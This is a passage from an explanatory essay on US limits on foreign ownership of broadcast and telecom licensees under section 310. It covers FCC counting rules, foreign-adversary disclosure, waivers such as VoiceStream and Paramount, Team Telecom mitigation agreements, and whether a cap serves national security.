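The company must exercise due diligence, and it must ask investors about their citizenship if it decides this is necessary to comply. It then adds up the foreign holdings it has found and divides the total by all its outstanding shares. In the FCC's example, a company with 100 shares finds one foreigner with six and another with four, so it reports 10% foreign ownership.

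The owners of the other 90 shares might include foreigners the company cannot reasonably identify. Their shares count in the total but not as foreign, so in effect the FCC presumes that an unidentified shareholder is American. The reported figure is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. Shareholders generally have to report a stake to the securities regulator only when it passes 5%. Six unconnected foreigners with 4.9% each would hold 29.4% of the company, and the company could still be in compliance if it had no other way to learn about them.

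The current test is a more workable answer to Behn's complaint than the 1934 test of record ownership, because a company must now consider the client behind an American broker if it has information about that client.

The FCC's 2016 order, *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies for Broadcast, Common Carrier and Aeronautical Radio*, uses "beneficial owner" more narrowly than usual, to mean only a person who can vote a share or direct how someone else votes it. A person with the right to the dividends or the sale price is an "equity interest holder". If a trustee in Boston votes shares for a family in Madrid that receives the dividends, the voting interest is American and the equity interest is foreign.

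Under its 2016 method, the FCC measures equity in listed companies by the number of shares rather than by the capital behind them, which it used for Fox. The foreigners in the earlier example, who held 20% of RCA's shares but 29% of its book capital, would be counted as holding 20% of its equity.

The FCC wanted the 2016 changes to help companies find new sources of capital. According to its summary, it also extended to broadcasters most of the procedures it already used for foreign investment in common carriers.

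Private companies can have the same difficulty, because their investors are often funds that have other funds as investors. The 2026 order lets them use the listed companies' method case by case. It also gives them a protection that listed companies already had. If a private company exceeds the limit because of a change it could not control or reasonably foresee, the FCC does not expect to punish it as long as it follows a set procedure and applies for approval. The application must cover all its foreign investors, including those the FCC has already approved. The National Association of Broadcasters objected that this was needless work. The FCC replied that it needed to review the company's foreign ownership as a whole and would concentrate on the new investors.

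The same order requires applicants to name the trustees of any trust whose stake is large enough to require disclosure. Before that, FCC staff had to ask for the names separately.

### Control by foreign adversaries

Under section 310, a share counts the same whether its owner is Canadian or Chinese. On the day it revised the counting rules in January 2026, the FCC also adopted *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026), an order that does distinguish between countries. The order, which took effect on 9 June 2026, requires a broad range of licence holders to state whether a foreign adversary owns or controls them, or whether they are under its "jurisdiction or direction". The law firm Akin's *FCC Adopts Expansive New Foreign Adversary Reporting Requirements in Latest Order* (2026) lists China, Cuba, Iran and Russia among the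 adversaries.

The threshold for presumed control by a foreign adversary is much lower than the limit in section 310. According to CAICT's *United States*, a summary by a Chinese government research institute, the FCC presumes control at 10%, and a company under such control must disclose everyone who holds 5% or more. If a Chinese investor has 12% of a mobile telephone company's parent, the company must treat the holding as presumed control by a foreign adversary, even though that holding alone is less than half the section 310 limit. A Canadian investor with 24% would not create the same presumption.

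The order also applies to companies that section 310(b) does not cover. *FCC Expands Oversight of Licensees and Other Regulated Entities*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, mentions equipment manufacturers and businesses that use radio only for internal communication. Congress exempted many of those private radio users from the ownership limits in 1974.

The words "jurisdiction or direction" cover more than share ownership. A company with no foreign shareholders might have to answer yes if one of the listed governments could tell it what to do. Hooper had similarly argued that ITT's loyalty was doubtful because of where it did business, but the alien limits of 1934 had no test for that.

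The order requires disclosure and does not set a cap, so a company that reports control by a foreign adversary does not automatically lose its licence. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), the FCC chairman wrote that almost four years earlier he had called for a public list of every licence holder owned or controlled by a foreign adversary's government, and that the order would produce it. The list will depend largely on the companies' own answers. The FCC estimates that about 18,000 organisations will respond and need an average of two hours each, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Seeks Foreign Control Data From 18,000 Firms*, a summary of a notice about the reporting form. Two hours is enough for a company that knows its owners, but tracing investors through several layers of funds could take far longer.

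## Permission to exceed the limit, and its conditions

In 2026 the FCC allowed foreigners to own up to 100% of two broadcasting companies. Congress had not raised the 25% limit on parent companies, but the public-interest clause of 1934 gives the FCC discretion to allow more.

### From ceiling to threshold

The clause Congress wrote lets a licence stand unless the FCC makes a finding against it. The FCC's rules reverse this by requiring approval in advance, so a company that goes over 25% without asking breaks the rules even if the investment does no harm. The FCC had already applied this requirement in practice before writing it into its rules for telephone companies in 2013.

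The statute still contains the one-fifth limit on the licensee itself, but since 2012 the FCC has declined to apply it to some indirect stakes in telephone companies if it finds them consistent with the public interest. Suppose a Spanish fund owns an American company that holds 30% of a mobile carrier, and somebody else controls the carrier. The fund's stake falls under the one-fifth limit because the American company is not the carrier's parent, but the FCC can allow it. The limit would still apply if the fund bought the 30% directly, or if the licensee were a television station.

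The parent limit covers broadcasters and telephone companies in the same sentence, but for years the FCC treated the two industries differently. For broadcasters, 25% was in effect a ceiling. The National Law Review reports that from 1934 to early 2013 the FCC approved only one stake above it, News Corp's in Fox, and otherwise refused even to consider such proposals.

Telephone companies could get permission to exceed the limit, at first under a reciprocity test that the FCC adopted in November 1995. The FCC would ask whether American companies could compete in the investor's home market, considering the law there, the price of connecting to the local network and the quality of the regulator. Schmidt describes the first case, which came 17 days later, when Deutsche Telekom and France Telecom were buying a combined 20% of Sprint. The FCC found that legal monopolies kept American carriers out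 of both countries, but approved the purchase because Sprint needed the capital and both governments had promised to open their markets before 1998. It did not consider national security relevant to the case, although foreign governments owned both investors.

In 1997 the United States and 68 other countries agreed through the World Trade Organization (WTO) to open their telecommunications markets. The FCC then replaced the reciprocity test for investors from WTO member countries with a presumption in their favour, according to Lacey, George and George, in *International Telecommunications Mergers*. These investors no longer had to show that their home markets were open, and anyone who opposed an investment had to show why the FCC should refuse it.

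The FCC did not agree to judge foreign investment in broadcast stations case by case until November 2013, after a coalition of media companies and advocacy groups had asked it to in 2012. In its announcement, reprinted by Media Confidential (2013), the FCC said that some people had seen the 25% figure as a bar "rather than as a trigger for the Commission to exercise its discretion". The FCC called the ruling a clarification, but it was a change of policy for broadcasters whose applications the FCC would previously have refused to consider.

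### Deutsche Telekom and VoiceStream

The WTO presumption had its hardest test in July 2000, when Deutsche Telekom agreed to buy all of VoiceStream for about $55 billion. VoiceStream, based in Washington State, was the seventh-largest American mobile operator, with 3.9 million customers at the end of that year. It used the same technical standard as European networks, which would help the merged company offer service on both continents. A month later Deutsche Telekom agreed to buy Powertel, a smaller carrier in the south-eastern states.

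The German government held 60% of the votes in Deutsche Telekom, partly through a state-controlled bank. Deutsche Telekom was paying for VoiceStream largely in new shares, which would reduce the government's stake to about 45%, as the FCC noted in its decision. VoiceStream would remain an American corporation whose subsidiaries held the radio licences, and Deutsche Telekom would own all its stock.

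This raised a legal question that the FCC had not settled. One part of section 310 bars foreign governments from holding any station licence, with no exception. Another lists foreign governments among the shareholders whose stake in a parent company may exceed 25% unless the FCC objects. The FCC could weigh the public interest and approve the purchase only if the absolute bar covered licences held directly by a government and not indirect stakes. Its approval depended on this reading, which gives effect to the words "foreign government" in the parent limit.

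Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina and Representative John Dingell of Michigan led the opposition in Congress. RCR Wireless reported that they pointed to the many Deutsche Telekom employees who still had the protected status of German government workers. In the summer of 2000 both men sponsored bills to bar any company from a licence if a foreign government held more than 25% of its ownership, votes or capital, directly or indirectly. The bills would not have let the FCC make exceptions. Another proposal would have cut off funding for the FCC's review of the merger for twelve months.

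Hollings gave up in October. The Senate's Republican leader, Trent Lott, had opposed his bill, the European Union had threatened a complaint at the WTO, and Stuart Eizenstat, the deputy Treasury secretary, had told Congress that "a ban is overkill". The FCC (2000) did grant Hollings's request to extend the comment period by 30 days.

A telephone company carries out wiretaps for the police and hands over customer records, so its staff can learn whom the government is investigating. Larry Parkinson, general counsel of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), told a House subcommittee in September 2000 that a foreign government that controlled a network could discover the targets and methods of American investigations, and how much the United States knew about that government's spies. The FBI also feared that it might lose its legal power to wiretap if a company moved its switches and records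 abroad.

The Navy had argued on similar grounds in 1934 for keeping foreigners off company boards. The FBI and the Justice Department instead negotiated a mitigation agreement, a contract in which a company accepts security conditions so that a foreign investment may go ahead.

On 15 December 2000 the companies and the FBI (2000) jointly asked the FCC to put off its decision while they negotiated. They filed the finished agreement in January. As Lacey and colleagues summarise it, the companies promised to:

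- configure the network so that it could carry out lawful American wiretaps and other court orders;
- make certain call and customer data available in the United States, if VoiceStream stored such data;
- take reasonable measures to monitor the use of their facilities and foreigners' access to them;
- give no foreign government any domestic communications, customer records or classified information without written consent from the Justice Department or a court;
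- tell the Justice Department and the FBI if a foreign government acquired or increased a stake in Deutsche Telekom.

The agreement did not change the German government's stake. Deutsche Telekom had to report it if the government bought more shares, but that clause did not require anyone's consent. The government also wrote to the White House that it would eventually sell its whole stake, but gave no date.

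On 24 April 2001, just over seven months after the companies applied, the FCC approved the purchase. It found that the public interest "would not be served by denying" 100% foreign ownership. It also made compliance with the agreement a condition of its approval, so the company would have to answer to the FCC as well as the Justice Department for any breach. In the agreement, the companies had also promised to resolve any security issues that the Justice Department and FBI might raise with CFIUS, which reviews foreign investments for national-security risk. CFIUS closed its file without comment, and the merger was complete by early June.

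This power did not extend to businesses that handled sensitive communications without needing the kind of licence that section 310 protects. In the same summer, for example, NTT Communications, whose parent was 46% owned by the Japanese government, was buying Verio, an American company that hosted websites. The FCC did not review the purchase, so the FBI used CFIUS to hold it up until NTT accepted similar limits on access to wiretap information.

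### The procedure today

The officials who negotiated such agreements became known as Team Telecom. President Trump gave the group a formal structure by executive order in April 2020, with the attorney general in the chair and the secretaries of defense and homeland security as members. A request to exceed the limit now goes through these steps:

1. The licensee files a petition for a declaratory ruling, a formal request for the FCC to decide how the law applies to its case. It needs one if total foreign ownership would pass the limit, or if a single foreign investor's stake would be large enough to need approval by name.
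2. The FCC publishes a notice and invites comments. Its Office of International Affairs leads the review, together with the Media Bureau if the licensee is a broadcaster, as the FCC (2026) explained when it revised its rules in January.
3. Team Telecom sends the company questions about matters such as its owners, its network and who can reach its data. It starts a 120-day review once it has the answers it needs.
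4. If standard conditions would not deal with the risk, Team Telecom can take another 90 days. It then advises the FCC to approve the petition, approve it subject to a mitigation agreement, or refuse it.
5. The FCC considers this advice along with the effects on competition, foreign policy and trade, and issues its ruling.

The FCC makes the final decision but routinely defers to the executive branch on security, according to Lewis's *New Objectives for CFIUS* (2005). The full wait is also longer than the 120-day review. Paramount, which owns the CBS television network, petitioned on 24 April 2026, and Team Telecom started its review clock 53 days later, on 16 June (MLex, *Paramount Global 120-day national security review started by US DOJ committee*, 2026).

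Like VoiceStream's, mitigation agreements still commonly cover cooperation with lawful wiretaps, control over who can access customer records, and notice of changes in ownership. Many also require the company to name a security contact and report every year on its compliance. Justice Department staff read the reports and can visit the company's premises. If they find a breach of the agreement, they can ask the FCC to act.

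The best-known case is China Telecom's American subsidiary, which gave the government written security assurances in 2007. In 2020 the Justice Department and other agencies recommended that the FCC revoke the subsidiary's authority to carry international calls, partly because it had broken those assurances. The FCC revoked it in October 2021. Because annual reports come from the company, an official who relies on them may learn of a breach late.

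### The petitions of 2025 and 2026

Connoisseur Media had two deals pending that would have taken it over the limit. In August 2026 the FCC cleared it for up to 100% foreign ownership (Coats, 2026, *FCC Gives Connoisseur the Green Light On Foreign Stake*). Spanish Broadcasting System has asked for permission on behalf of investors from the Cayman Islands, Jersey, Ireland and Japan (Coats, 2026, *SBS Foreign Ownership Could Jump To 67% Under FCC Petition*). The FCC has also let iHeartMedia add new foreign investors to those already approved (Law360, *FCC Says OK To New Foreign Investors In IHeart Radio*).

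| Company | Petition | Foreign ownership expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connoisseur Media | November 2025, amended April 2026 | Over 25% | Up to 100% approved, August 2026 |
| Paramount | April 2026 | 49.5% of equity | Up to 100% of equity approved, September 2026 |
| Spanish Broadcasting System | Reported September 2026 | Up to 67% | Under review in September 2026 |

Paramount's petition was the most disputed. The company wanted foreign money for its $81 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns the news channel CNN. Three government investment funds were to supply $24 billion. According to TV Tech's *Paramount Will be 49.5% Foreign Owned After WBD Merger*, Saudi Arabia's fund would own 15.1% of the combined company's equity, the United Arab Emirates' fund 12.8% and Qatar's 10.6%, or 38.5% together. Other foreigners would hold another 11%. The funds would have no vote,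 because the family of Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, would own all the voting shares.

The FCC's Media Bureau granted the petition on 17 September 2026. The ruling's terms, reported in *FCC Approves Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger Foreign Investment* (Manfredi, 2026), allow more foreign ownership than the companies had planned. Each foreign investor the FCC approved by name can hold up to 20% of the equity without a new petition. The three funds could therefore hold 60% together, and all foreign investors combined could hold 100%.

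The Bureau reasoned that more capital would strengthen broadcasting and that the funds could not "wield any influence, let alone control" over the stations (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *FCC grants Paramount's indirect ownership request for Gulf funds in Warner Bros*). Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the FCC, replied that an investment of this size buys influence over "what gets said and made".

The Bureau's conclusion about control is well supported, since the Ellisons have every vote and are the largest shareholder. Its claim about influence is harder to accept. Investors without votes can still refuse to put in more money, so managers who expect to need it have a reason to avoid offending them. But Paramount may not depend heavily on these investors, because the Ellisons and their partner RedBird Capital might have been able to cover the funding gap themselves. The merger is on hold until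 courts hear challenges from twelve states and the Writers Guild of America, with a trial due in March 2027.

### Discretion and its costs

Under the Hollings and Dingell bills, the FCC would have had to treat Germany, a NATO ally, the same as China. With discretion, it could let VoiceStream have the capital and address the FBI's concerns by contract. Lewis considers foreign acquisitions of American companies "almost always harmless", and if that is right, a fixed cap blocks many safe investors for each dangerous one.

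However, the FCC's categories do not separate allies from adversaries very well, because the 1997 presumption favours WTO members, and China joined the WTO in 2001. Distinguishing them depends mostly on the security agencies' advice in each case, and sometimes on a different review. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, withdrew from the Paramount deal in 2025 after its involvement threatened to trigger a CFIUS review, according to a statement by Gomez that the FCC published in May 2026. She added that reports had since named Tencent again as a possible investor.

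Delay is the easiest burden of the review to measure. The FCC took 218 days to review VoiceStream and 146 to review Paramount. Connoisseur, a much smaller company, waited about eight and a half months, although it amended its petition partway through. NTT had to extend its offer for Verio six times. None of these buyers gave up, so these cases are evidence of inconvenience more than of lost investment, but they leave out investors who never applied because they expected a long review.

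Harold Furchtgott-Roth, an FCC commissioner at the time of the VoiceStream purchase, objected more to how the agencies used the delay. RCR Wireless reported that he had complained in an earlier case of "the hijacking of our license transfer authority". In that case, the FBI and the Justice Department filed their papers after the comment period and then negotiated behind closed doors, while the companies could not close their deal. A company in that position has little choice but to accept conditions, whether or not the risk justifies them. Furchtgott-Roth (2001), in *Statement of Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth*, also regretted the delay in the Deutsche Telekom case but wrote that closed-door bargaining had not caused it.

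Political pressure has come from both directions. In 2000, members of Congress tried to stop the FCC's review by cutting off its funds, while the White House asked the FBI to soften its testimony for fear of damaging trade relations. In March 2026, weeks before Paramount filed its petition, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, called the Warner purchase a "good deal" that should get through "pretty quickly". The remark does not prove that he had prejudged the question of foreign ownership, but his opinion mattered because the FCC can allow a company to exceed the limit.

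Gomez had asked for the full commission to vote on Paramount, but the FCC left the decision to its staff. She had also asked for the company's agreements with its foreign investors to be made public. Those agreements would show whether the funds have any say over budgets, appointments or a later sale, so they are the best available check on the Bureau's finding that the funds have no influence.

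## Does a foreign-ownership cap protect national security?

When the FCC decides whether a company may exceed the limit, it has to judge particular investors. Under a cap without exceptions nobody makes that judgement, and a pension fund in Toronto counts the same as a company that takes orders from a hostile government. The security argument for such a blunt rule has four premises:

1. Foreign owners may use a company against the country in which it operates.
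2. They would do so through shares, votes or seats on the board.
3. A fixed cap closes those routes.
4. No cheaper measure protects the country as well.

The argument needs all four premises. For example, a cap is the wrong policy if foreign owners are dangerous but officials could stop them at lower cost by reviewing each purchase.

### Are foreign owners a threat?

Some foreign owners have used radio stations in ways that harmed the host country. Reed Hundt, then the FCC's chairman, described a case in written testimony for a hearing on 3 March 1995, printed in the House Committee on Commerce's *Trade Implication of Foreign Ownership Restrictions on Telecommunications Companies* (1995). In the first days of the First World War, two high-powered East Coast stations licensed to American subsidiaries of German corporations broke American neutrality orders by warning two German naval vessels.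 Hundt did not name the stations, but the one at Sayville fits the description. The Attorney General had said in 1912 that it must get its licence.

The best-documented case of owners using a communications company for spying is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it in 1970, and for decades they read messages from machines whose codes they had weakened. Journalists revealed the purchase in 2020. A Swiss cap on foreign ownership would probably not have stopped it, because the two agencies hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein.

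Lewis adds that Chinese intelligence services have used stakes in foreign companies to get export-restricted technology. In all these cases a government backed the owner or had a use for the company. An ordinary foreign shareholder wants dividends, and would lose the investment if the company were caught helping an enemy. Section 310 counts both kinds of owner toward the same total.

A reasonable argument for treating allies and adversaries alike is that countries move from one group to the other. Larry Irving, an assistant secretary of commerce, reminded the 1995 hearing that seven months before Iraq invaded Kuwait, few people had foreseen the break with Iraq. Germany is a better example. A list of friendly countries drawn up in October 1912, when the Attorney General gave his opinion on Sayville, would have included Germany, but the United States was at war with it less than five years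 later.

A cap protects only partly against a friendly country turning hostile, since investors from that country could already hold stakes up to the limit. When Representative Paul Gillmor asked what would happen if such a country had bought a broadcaster before turning hostile, Hundt answered that the FCC could revoke the licence. It could do so whether the foreign stake was 20% or 100%.

The case for a cap also depends on domestic owners being safer. A citizenship test does not measure loyalty, and an American can sell secrets or take a bribe. The Navy distrusted ITT in 1934, although foreigners held less than a tenth of its stock. A better reason to single out foreigners is that their governments can put pressure on them. Lewis quotes the FBI's general counsel, who warned in 2000 that even a privately held foreign owner might be subject to its government's "influence and directives".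 An owner who lives in Shanghai, with family and property there, may be unable to refuse an order. But an American company that earns half its profits in China is exposed to similar pressure, and an ownership cap does not measure that exposure.

### Influence without shares

Lewis argues that officials should ask whether foreign ownership adds to the risk of spying, given the other ways a foreign government could spy. If it can get the same information another way, blocking the purchase does not improve security. Buying a telephone company takes billions of dollars and attracts regulators' attention. Recruiting one of its employees, or getting an agent hired there, may be cheaper and work better. Spies can also secretly tap a fibre-optic cable, and foreign partner companies already handle international calls.

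BiPaolo (1996), a State Department official at a US military college, argues in *Foreign Ownership Restrictions in Communications and "Cultural" Trade* that Section 310 makes espionage or sabotage by a foreign power harder but does not prevent it. The foreign agents must find an accomplice who works for a licensed company, and pay or coerce that person.

Making the job harder still has some value, however, and BiPaolo's own scenarios suggest that an owner could do much that an accomplice could not. The foreign owner of a telephone company might install equipment to record traffic, supposedly for quality control, and let its government listen. It might also tamper with the switches that route calls, so that it could make part of the network fail at a chosen moment. An owner can order such work, choose the supplier and appoint the manager who signs it off, whereas an accomplice on the staff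 would have to hide it from the employer. Lewis's comparison is therefore more convincing for the theft of particular information than for long preparation to disable a network.

Contracts and patents can also give a foreigner influence without any shares. American Marconi's dependence on its British parent's patents showed this, as did RCA's agreements with foreign companies, which did not count towards the limit in its charter. Debt can give influence too, and an ordinary loan does not count as foreign ownership because it is not capital stock. Suppose Americans own every share of a company with $100 million in assets, and it owes $80 million to a foreign bank. The loan agreement might require the bank's consent before the company sells a station or borrows more, and might let the bank demand immediate repayment if the company breaks a condition. The bank has no votes, but it can influence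 a company that cannot repay $80 million at short notice.

### How foreign investors own Chinese internet companies

Chinese internet companies are the largest example of investors using contracts to get around a foreign-ownership cap. In 2001 China limited foreigners to 50% of a company offering "value-added" telecommunications services, a category that includes many commercial websites. Other rules bar foreigners completely from fields such as online news. In 2024 the government began to lift the 50% limit for some services in trial areas. Long before then, foreigners had invested many billions of dollars in companies that these rules appeared to close to them.

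They did so through a structure that accountants call a variable interest entity, meaning a company that somebody controls by some means other than a majority of its votes. Sina, which ran a popular web portal, used it to sell shares in New York in 2000, and Alibaba and Tencent later used versions of it. It usually works like this:

1. The founders form a company abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, and foreign investors buy its shares.
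2. The Cayman company sets up a wholly owned subsidiary in China, which does not itself hold a restricted licence.
3. Chinese citizens, often the founders, own a separate Chinese company that holds the licence and runs the website.
4. The licensed company agrees to pay its profits to the subsidiary as fees for technical services.
5. The Chinese citizens give the subsidiary the right to vote their shares, pledge the shares to it as security, and grant it an option to buy them if the law ever allows.

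The licensed company's register lists only Chinese shareholders, so its foreign ownership is 0%. But the foreign investors have a claim to nearly all its profits, and on paper their Cayman company directs its shareholders' votes.

A contractual claim on a company is weaker than ownership. In 2011 Yahoo, which held about 43% of Alibaba, disclosed that Alibaba had moved its payments business, Alipay, to a company controlled by Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder. Ma said Alipay had to be Chinese-owned to get a licence from the central bank. Yahoo and another large shareholder, SoftBank of Japan, negotiated compensation but did not get Alipay back. Investors with such a claim depend on the Chinese shareholders to keep their word and on Chinese courts to enforce contracts designed to avoid a Chinese rule.

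The Chinese government has known about these contracts for more than twenty years. In 2015 it published a draft law that would have classified companies by who actually controlled them, bringing many that use the contracts under the foreign-investment rules. The law it passed in 2019 does not mention the contracts. One likely reason is that the arrangement suits the government. Foreign money comes in, but the licence, the servers and the managers stay in China, where officials can give orders. Although the cap failed to limit foreigners' financial stake, they were still not in a position to defy the state.

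An American regulator would have more ways to catch such a scheme. The FCC can look at capital and profits, as it did in the Fox case, and a licensee needs its consent for any transfer of control, including by contract. But once investors use contracts this way, checking the percentage of shares they hold is not enough, and the regulator has to read the contracts and decide who is in charge.

### What the cap does not cover

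A cap reliably stops a foreigner from openly buying most of a licensed company, but it doesn't cover companies that can do similar damage without the kind of licence it applies to. J. Gregory Sidak, a critic of section 310 at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute, made this argument in a 1995 draft that BiPaolo quotes. The limits apply to common carriers such as telephone companies, but not to a private satellite service that carries messages only for particular customers. Sidak wrote that a rich enemy who wanted to send secrets out of the country would be "perfectly happy" with the private service. He also thought that if foreigners with transmitters were the danger, it was odd that Congress had let them become licensed radio amateurs in the 1970s.

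These examples show that Congress did not apply its own reasoning consistently, but they don't show that the cap is useless where it applies. Supporters of section 310 could answer that one weakness in security is no reason to create another. The private satellite example also concerns a customer sending secrets, whereas a public telephone company carries other people's secrets. According to BiPaolo, the US government had no network of its own for most purposes and depended on private companies even for military command. A foreigner who controlled one of those companies could learn or disrupt things that a satellite customer could not.

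The gaps in the cap matter more for propaganda. Representative Gene Taylor of Mississippi, the only member of Congress to testify at the 1995 hearing, defended the cap mainly on this ground. He said that televised pictures of a dead American soldier in Mogadishu had driven the United States out of Somalia, and asked what Saddam Hussein could do with his own station and 24 hours a day to fill. But American-owned broadcasters had shown those pictures, so the cap would not have kept them off the air. The cap also did not apply to cable television, although cable companies produced programmes too. As for Saddam Hussein, Hundt said he could not imagine the FCC deciding that it was in the public interest for an enemy nation to hold any communications licence.

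Irving gave a more careful reason for limiting foreign ownership of broadcasters. He argued that the US government has reason to care who owns stations because it does not regulate what they say. Representative Rick White of Washington State asked which foreign views Americans should not hear, and Irving did not name any. The question raises a constitutional problem, since a rule meant to keep certain opinions off the air is hard to reconcile with free speech. In *Foreign Investment in American Telecommunications*, Sidak (1997) argues that the restrictions violate that freedom and that Congress should repeal them. He also argues that they no longer serve a security purpose, if they ever did, and that they keep prices high and hold back innovation for American consumers.

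### Closing or taking over stations in an emergency

The government already had another protection against a disloyal station owner. Section 6 of the Radio Act of 1927 let the president suspend the rules for any or all stations, close a station and have its equipment removed, or put it under the control of a government department. He could use these powers after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a "state of public peril or disaster" or another national emergency. He could also use them to preserve American neutrality, which German stations had made a problem in 1914. Every licence had to state that it was subject to these powers.

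The owner was entitled to fair compensation. Under section 7 the president decided the amount and asked Congress for the money. If, for example, the president set $400,000 and the owner thought it too low, the owner received three-quarters of it, or $300,000, and could sue for the rest.

Congress kept the government's power to seize stations in section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934, which is still in force. In 1942 it extended the power to wired networks, but only for a war or a threat of war. BiPaolo treats section 606 as the government's last resort if a hostile owner gets past every other check. Before the 1927 Act passed, some members of Congress had seen little need for ownership limits because the government could already seize stations "in time of war or peril".

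Unlike a cap, this power imposes almost no burden until the president uses it, and it works against any owner, including a disloyal American. But the president may use it too late, which is why the Navy had called it "not sufficient" in 1932. In the case of the German stations, the president already had a similar power under the 1912 Act, but according to Hundt the warnings went out in the first days of the war. A cap would have kept the German owners out years earlier, though it might not have stopped the messages, because a German agent could have tried to send a disguised telegram through an American-owned station.

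The government also has to know that something is wrong before it seizes a station. If a company is secretly copying calls, the president has no reason to proclaim an emergency. The seizure power is therefore a good substitute for a cap against open misuse of a station in wartime, but not against spying in peacetime.

### Reviewing each purchase instead

Reviewing investors individually can identify a dangerous buyer before the sale and let the others through. The Exon-Florio amendment of 1988 gave the president power to block foreign takeovers that threaten national security, and CFIUS reviews foreign takeovers on the president's behalf. BiPaolo thinks an obvious enemy would probably not apply to the FCC for a licence, and would be refused if it did. Even without section 310, CFIUS would probably stop a purchase by such an enemy.

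The sale of Global Crossing, which Lewis describes, shows that a review can distinguish between foreign buyers. The company owned a $20 billion fibre-optic network connecting 27 countries, and the Defense Department was a customer. It went bankrupt in 2002. Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong made an offer but withdrew it after a long CFIUS review, because officials feared that China would use Hutchison to gain access to the network. Singapore Technologies Telemedia, which Singapore's government partly owned, received approval in 2003 and took a 71% stake. A firm 25% cap on foreign ownership of Global Crossing would have kept out both companies.

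One objection that supporters of a cap can make to relying on reviews is that the evidence is often secret. Lewis reports that senior Chinese officials were "reputedly" among Hutchison's shareholders and calls the fear of Chinese spying reasonable, but the public never saw proof. An investor cannot easily answer an accusation it has not seen. To apply the cap in section 310, the FCC only has to show that foreigners hold more than the permitted share, which doesn't require secret evidence. However, Congress heard secret evidence about the cap too. In 1995, Senator Robert Byrd reported the FBI's "grave concern" about foreign penetration of the telecommunications market, but the agencies explained their concerns to Congress behind closed doors, so outsiders cannot fully judge whether the country needs the cap.

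Officials can also use a review to get concessions that have little to do with the risk. Executives of one foreign telecommunications company told Lewis that American agencies had delayed its purchase of a US company to get its help intercepting communications in a Caribbean country. The company gave up the purchase, partly for that reason. The executives are anonymous, and their account is impossible to check. Under a fixed percentage cap, the agencies would have had nothing to bargain with.

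A review often ends in a mitigation agreement that someone has to enforce. When Lewis wrote in 2005, no agency was clearly responsible for checking whether companies kept their promises, which he thought made the whole process "somewhat questionable". The government has since given Team Telecom a formal role, but it still relies heavily on the companies' own reports. A cap also needs monitoring because shares change hands, but officials only have to track ownership, rather than inspect a company's switches and data centres for years.

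Hundt told the 1995 hearing that measuring foreign ownership was easy. He said that companies supplied the data, that the FCC could verify it, and that the agency could administer a limit of 30%, 35% or 50% just as well. His example was British Telecom's investment in the American carrier MCI, where the FCC had calculated a foreign stake of more than 28%. That case was fairly simple because it involved one large, well-known investor. The count is much harder for a company with thousands of shareholders, some of whom it cannot identify. A cap is easy to apply if officials accept an approximate count, but much less so if they need an accurate one.

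The last objection to reviews is that companies and politicians can lobby over every decision, as they did over VoiceStream and Paramount. To change a true cap, they have to change the law, which is slower and more public. In 1995, for example, both houses of Congress were willing to relax the 25% limit for telephone companies from countries that opened their own markets. They abandoned the idea, according to BiPaolo, because they could not reconcile their versions. But a cap can also survive this way after most legislators have stopped believing in it.

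### What the cap costs

H.R. 514, the bill before the 1995 hearing, would have repealed the limits on foreign investment in radio licensees. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Oxley of Ohio, cited the largest figures, which came from a survey by the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group. The survey estimated that American telecommunications companies could earn another $75 billion in revenue if foreign markets were open to them, and that about $3.6 billion in profit would come back to the United States.

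Those are estimates of what American companies would gain if other countries opened their markets. They measure the cost of the American cap only if the cap kept those markets closed. Sam Ginn, who ran the mobile telephone company AirTouch, said that it did. When he asked foreign ministers, including one in Portugal, why he could own only 25% of a network, they told him that the United States imposed the same limit on their companies.

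Other witnesses gave reasons to doubt that repeal would have changed much. Paul Wondrasch of AT&T pointed out that Germany had no limit on foreign ownership but had given Deutsche Telekom a legal monopoly on ordinary telephone calls. Representative Edward Markey made a similar point about Japan, saying that no law stopped an American company from buying a broadcaster there, but no American company had any chance of doing so. AT&T wanted to keep the American limits until other countries offered something in return. Ginn replied that this would not work on most countries, because their companies had no money to invest in the United States.

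The 1997 WTO agreement fits AT&T's view better than Ginn's, because WTO members reached it while section 310 was still law. The FCC's discretion to allow more than 25% foreign ownership seems to have been enough of a concession. The $75 billion is therefore a poor measure of what the cap itself cost.

The evidence on lost capital is more direct, but no witness estimated how much foreign investment the cap had kept out, or how much it had added to Americans' bills. Gregory Schmidt, an executive of LIN Television, which owned or operated stations in eight cities, expected to need a lot of money to convert them to digital broadcasting. The cap limited how much of it he could raise abroad, but did not limit his competitors in cable. Motorola needed foreign partners for Iridium, a $3.3 billion system of 66 satellites for mobile telephones. The FCC eventually decided that the system was not a common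 carrier, so the cap did not apply. But Motorola had planned the project for years without knowing whether it would, and John Major, a senior vice president, said the uncertainty had complicated its financing.

Section 310 also caused diplomatic problems. BiPaolo describes how Canada put heavy tariffs on a Canadian edition of *Sports Illustrated* and removed an American country-music channel from its cable systems. When the United States complained that this was protectionist, it was told that section 310 was too. American television networks told the committee that foreign authorities had refused to let them use their own satellite equipment abroad, sometimes citing section 310. But the networks were complaining about the ban on licences for foreign governments, which a higher cap would not have changed.

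### Did the radio caps prevent any harm?

No public source describes a foreign plot that the radio caps stopped. Hooper named no leak from ITT in 1934, and none of the witnesses in 1995 described an attempt that section 310 had defeated. The cap did force out some owners. According to BiPaolo, the government cited section 310 in 1986 when it refused to renew the licences of 13 television stations that a Mexican media company partly owned, but BiPaolo does not suggest that the stations had harmed anyone.

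The lack of examples is weak evidence about whether a cap works. If it does work, the dangerous investor never applies, buys something else or sells out early, and leaves no record of what he would have done. One would expect a history without incidents whether the cap had deterred attackers, nobody had wanted to attack, or the attackers had used a bribed engineer whom nobody caught.

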